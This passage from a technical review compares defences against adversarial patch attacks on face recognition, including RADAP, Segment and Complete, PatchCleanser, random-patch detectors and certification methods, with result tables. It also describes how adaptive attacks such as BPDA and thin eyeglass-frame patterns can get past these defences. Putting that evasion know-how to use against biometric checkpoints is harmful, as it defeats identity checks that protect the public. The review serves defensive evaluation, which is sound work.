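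The training also gives more weight to errors at the patch's edges. It multiplies the error on each pixel by *e*^(*β*·edge), where *β* is 1 and "edge" measures how abruptly the true patch region begins or ends at that pixel. Inside the patch, or well away from it, the edge value is 0 and the weight is 1. Beside a straight vertical edge, the published formula gives an edge value of 4 and a weight of about 55.

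Because the segmenter is itself a neural network, an attacker who has a copy can design a pattern that it overlooks. RADAP's split-and-fill step is meant to counter this:

1. The program divides the 112 × 112 picture into an 8 × 8 grid, so that each cell measures 14 × 14 pixels.
2. It counts the marked pixels in each cell.
3. It covers the whole cell if the count is above 14, and otherwise clears it.

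The attacker must now keep the segmenter from marking more than 14 of a cell's 196 pixels, or about 7%. The step relies on a perturbation filling a noticeable part of each cell it touches. A line one pixel wide that runs straight across a cell fills 14 pixels, so the program would leave it uncovered. A line two pixels wide would fill 28, so the program would cover it and it would lose its effect. Ordinary eyeglass frames are probably thick enough for RADAP to cover, but it might leave scattered dots or very thin wire frames uncovered.

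### Closed-set results

Liu and colleagues compared the five defences on their closed-set MobileFaceNet system, with the PGD dodging attack from their test of DOA. The attacker knew the recogniser but ignored the defence. In the table, the first column of numbers gives accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the rest give robust accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
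| JPEG compression | 88.57% | 29.96% | 32.44% | 0.02% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 87.59% | 47.26% | 60.75% | 13.35% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% |
| Segment and Complete | 92.97% | 30.76% | 90.66% | 79.24% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 94.00% | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% |
| RADAP with split-and-fill | 94.01% | 84.72% | 91.28% | 83.55% |

Every defence does best against stickers. Without split-and-fill, RADAP comes within 0.03 percentage points of the accuracy the same recogniser reaches with exactly the perturbed pixels covered, so almost all its remaining errors come from part of the face being hidden. Split-and-fill lowers accuracy on glasses by 7 points because it also covers skin and eyes beside the pattern.

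Liu and colleagues developed RADAP and also chose the settings for the defences they compared it with, which may have put those defences at a disadvantage. They do not state what patch size they set PatchCleanser to handle, although its performance depends heavily on that choice. The recognisers also differ, because the Segment and Complete row uses one trained with rectangular cut-outs and the RADAP row uses one trained with Fourier shapes. The next table removes that difference by pairing each detector with the same recogniser.

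| Recogniser's training | Defence | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Segment and Complete | 3.69% | 82.21% | 48.92% |
| Ordinary | RADAP without split-and-fill | 63.81% | 82.97% | 61.94% |
| Fourier cut-outs | Segment and Complete | 29.50% | 92.49% | 83.47% |
| Fourier cut-outs | RADAP without split-and-fill | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% |

The two detectors perform almost equally on stickers when used with the same recogniser, but they still differ by about 60 points on glasses. RADAP's advantage on glasses therefore comes from its detector.

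### Why frames escape a defence that stops stickers

A thin shape has a lot of edge for its area. If a segmenter misses one pixel along every border, 8% of the pattern stays visible on a 50 × 50 pixel sticker, and 40% stays visible on a strip five pixels wide.

The completion step in Segment and Complete can't repair such gaps in a frame. If a frame is 120 pixels wide and 40 high and its rims fill 1,500 pixels, the smallest square around it has 14,400 pixels. The square and the rims then differ on 12,900 pixels, or 90% of the square. A smaller square around one lens matches no better, because the empty lens opening and the other half of the frame both count as differences. Several stickers can also cause errors in the completion step, since it compares each square with all the marked pixels at once. But the segmenter covers most of a solid sticker even without completion.

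Rectangular training patches explain only part of Segment and Complete's failure on glasses. When Liu and colleagues trained RADAP's segmenter on rectangular patches, accuracy on glasses was 78.55%, below the 91% from training on Fourier patches but far above Segment and Complete's accuracy. Random rectangles include long, thin ones, which may prepare a segmenter for frames better than squares do. Segment and Complete could also fail by covering too much, because a completed square over the eyes would hide features that the recogniser needs.

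The glasses region in these tests was probably larger than a thin frame. A thinner frame should be even harder to segment, though it would also give the attacker fewer pixels.

### Results on open-set systems

Liu and colleagues then put the same segmenter, without retraining it, in front of five open-set models. The models were trained on MS-Celeb-1M and tested on LFW. Three were versions of MobileFaceNet, one was a larger convolutional network and one was a Swin transformer. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that each system still accepted at a false acceptance rate of 0.001, as a range for the MobileFaceNets and a single figure for the transformer.

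| Defence and model | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, MobileFaceNets | 7–9% | 38–44% | 0.1–0.2% |
| JPEG, transformer | 91% | 94% | 77% |
| Smoothing, MobileFaceNets | 29–42% | 88–91% | 50–58% |
| Smoothing, transformer | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Segment and Complete, MobileFaceNets | 0–0.7% | 97–98% | 38–56% |
| Segment and Complete, transformer | 2% | 99.6% | 86% |
| RADAP with split-and-fill, MobileFaceNets | 73–84% | 97–98% | 67–68% |
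| RADAP with split-and-fill, transformer | 98% | 99% | 93% |

Segment and Complete again stops sticker perturbations but almost never eyeglass ones. RADAP performs worse on face masks with the small networks, perhaps because covering the lower face pushes some genuine pairs below the strict threshold.

On the transformer, simple smoothing scores within a point of RADAP. An operator might gain more from changing the recogniser than from adding a detector, at least against attackers who ignore the defence. The advantage did not appear in the closed-set tests, where the transformer with smoothing identified only 43% of photographs with glasses and 10% of those with face masks. The open-set table has no results without a defence, so readers cannot tell how much of the transformer's score comes from the filter.

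### Attacks that take the defence into account

PGD needs a gradient through the whole system, and some defences block it. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a segmenter's threshold turns probabilities into zeros and ones, so small changes to a pixel often have no effect on the output. This can make a defence look stronger than it is. To get a usable gradient, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to obtain the output but substitutes a smooth function when calculating the gradient.

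Liu and colleagues calculated the gradient for JPEG and smoothing as if the filter left the picture unchanged. For the two segmenters, they replaced the threshold with an S-shaped curve. The attacker again wanted to dodge recognition by MobileFaceNet.

| Defence | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 1.33% | 2.94% | 0.00% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 18.09% | 25.11% | 0.00% |
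| PatchCleanser | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% |
| Segment and Complete | 14.42% | 88.88% | 69.83% |
| RADAP without split-and-fill | 16.45% | 71.90% | 4.61% |
| RADAP with split-and-fill | 82.85% | 91.15% | 81.81% |

JPEG loses nearly all its benefit. *Local Gradients Smoothing* calls its method by far the most resistant to BPDA of the defences it compared, and the method does keep more accuracy than JPEG here. But in tests by Liu, Levine and colleagues with a 100 × 100 patch on COCO, smoothing fell from 35.2 to 15.9 and JPEG from 37.2 to 18.0, both close to the undefended detector's 14.4.

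RADAP without split-and-fill did worse than Segment and Complete on stickers and face masks, probably because Segment and Complete trains its segmenter on attacks against that segmenter. On COCO, this training raised the score under adaptive attack from 18.7 to 40.5, and completion added only another 3.5 points. Nobody appears to have combined this training with RADAP's Fourier patches.

The high scores for RADAP with split-and-fill are promising but may fall under a better attack. Counting pixels and filling cells is an all-or-nothing operation, like the segmenter's threshold, but Liu and colleagues describe a smooth substitute only for the threshold. A more direct attack would try to push the pixel count in each cell below 14. It could also try to make the segmenter mark cells outside the perturbation, because dodging succeeds if enough of the face is covered.

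The adaptive attacks do not appear to have been close to the strongest possible. Segment and Complete was more accurate on Fourier shapes under the adaptive attack (26.29%) than under the ordinary one (21.83%). An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a thorough search should leave accuracy no higher than the ordinary attack does. The PatchCleanser figures are identical to those in the earlier table, so the attack apparently did not use knowledge of the covers.

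### Rejecting suspicious photographs

*A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) describes a defence that rejects attacked photographs instead of repairing them. It cuts each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid of patches with randomly placed dividing lines, enlarges the patches and passes each one to a detector. It rejects the photograph if the detector finds an attack in any patch. The attacker therefore has to fool the detector on all nine patches without knowing where the cuts will fall.

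Xie and colleagues tested hat and glasses patterns computed against an ArcFace model. They used one photograph of each of 526 people and made one dodging and one impersonation attack per object for each person. The table gives the share of attacks missed by detectors that look at the whole photograph, nine equal pieces or nine random pieces. Ranges in the table span the results from several detector networks.

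| Object and attacker's knowledge of the detector | Whole photograph | Equal pieces | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, none | 0–0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Hat, design only | 9–47% | 0% | 0–4% |
| Hat, design and weights | 100% | 95% | 59% |
| Glasses, none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Glasses, design only | 3–19% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.6% |
| Glasses, design and weights | 99% | 69% | 37% |

Even the simplest version of the detector is almost perfect against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Cutting the photograph into pieces also protects well against an attacker who knows the detector's design but not its weights. An attacker who has the weights still gets most hats and more than a third of glasses past the random version. Hats may evade the detector more often because their larger area leaves more room to satisfy two objectives at once.

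The rates for fully informed attackers are probably too low. Xie and colleagues gave the goal of fooling the detector a weight of only 0.001 in the attack's loss. When they raised it to 0.1 in a test where the attacker knew the design but not the trained weights, the detector missed 9% of glasses instead of 0.6%, and 3% of hats instead of 0%.

The detector can work without the object's exact outline. After training on random combinations of polygons and circles, it missed no hats or glasses in tests where the attacker ignored the detector, but it wrongly rejected 4% of normal VGGFace photographs. The defence relies on adversarial patterns looking different from ordinary objects. Xie and colleagues do not report how often it rejects people in harmless patterned glasses, and they did not test face masks or printed objects.

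### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can work on a particular photograph. For patches, the proof covers every possible pattern and every permitted position, and it holds even if the attacker knows the defence completely.

PatchCleanser offers such a proof. The tester takes a clean photograph of Anna and tries every pair of covers. If the classifier answers Anna every time, no permitted patch can change PatchCleanser's answer on that photograph. The argument runs as follows:

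- Some cover hides the whole patch. With that cover in place, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one with the same cover, so the answer is Anna. The first round can't agree on a wrong name.
- A wrong minority answer can't win the second round, because one of the second covers hides the patch and brings back Anna.
- If Anna is the minority answer, she passes the second round, because every pair that includes the right cover gives Anna.

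Certified robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that pass this check. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects, it was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 83.9% accuracy without an attack. The check requires the correct answer, so the figure estimates how often the defence will hold in use but doesn't certify the result for a new photograph of an unidentified person.

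A guarantee for one small square says nothing about an object that extends beyond it. Xiang and colleagues also analyse other rectangles and two patches, and a certificate for a rectangle large enough to contain a frame would protect against the frame as well. The difficulty is how much of the face the covers would then hide. As *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, points out, larger patches need larger covers. For an image *n* pixels wide, a patch *p* pixels wide and *k* cover positions in that direction, the spacing *s* and cover width *m* are

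*s* = (*n* − *p* + 1)/*k*, rounded up

*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

With *n* = 224, *p* = 32 and *k* = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and the cover is 64 pixels wide. The same calculation in both directions gives the sizes below.

| Area to hide, in pixels | One cover | Share of image hidden by one cover | Most that two covers can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 square | 64 × 64 | 8% | 16% |
| 150 × 50 eye region | 162 × 79 | 26% | 51% |
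| 160 × 80 flat face mask from *FACESEC* | 170 × 104 | 35% | 70% |

To certify a photograph against the face mask, the recogniser would have to identify the person under every pair of covers, which can hide up to 70% of the picture. Some pairs would hide nearly all of a tightly cropped face. Using more cover positions would allow smaller covers, though never smaller than the object, and would take longer to check. Certifying against three separate stickers requires either one cover across most of the face or a method that handles several patches.

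### Certification work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods improve these guarantees mostly for objects other than faces. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the two rounds with one. They place the covers so that exactly *k* of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the answers disagree and one name appears exactly *k* times, the program returns that name. Otherwise, it returns the most frequent name. On ImageNet, they report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, and about 67% for a square 130 pixels wide, which fills a third of the image.

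The published decision rule seems to leave a gap. Suppose six of 36 covers hide the patch and give Anna. If the attacker's pattern yields Anna under one more cover and Berta under the other 29, Anna appears seven times instead of six, and the program returns Berta. A valid certificate would have to rule this out. CertMask also assumes a solid rectangle of known size. Lyu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, its ten-class subset ImageNette and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, none of which is a face recognition test.

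Other certificates guarantee a warning instead of the right answer. HiCert, from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), covers one part of the image at a time and issues a warning if the classifier's answers differ or it is unsure. One cover hides much less of a face than two, so this approach might extend more easily to larger objects. Zhou and colleagues mention a criminal who uses a face sticker to pass as a law-abiding citizen at a checkpoint, but the main results they highlight are for ImageNet, again with one square patch.

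*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed for deployed systems, where it is unknown whether a photograph already carries a patch. The method applies up to four covers and can certify an answer even for an attacked picture. It certified answers for 35.1% of the successfully attacked ImageNet pictures when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. The other test collections were ImageNette and CIFAR-10, so this work did not include faces either.

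Certification is still far from handling several stickers. In the same paper, two existing methods, PatchCURE and VOT-CrossCert, could not certify any 224 × 224 picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels. Together those patches fill 9% of the picture, less than half the area of the three stickers in *FACESEC*.

*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that in principle fits irregular objects better. It divides the pixels into groups and lets the attacker change a limited number of them. The groups need not touch each other, so they could represent three stickers or the parts of an eyeglass frame. On an adversarially trained network, the method verified up to 91% of the samples, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. Nakagawa and colleagues demonstrated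 it on images of digits, and the calculation grows quickly with the size of the network, so applying it to a modern face recogniser would be much harder.
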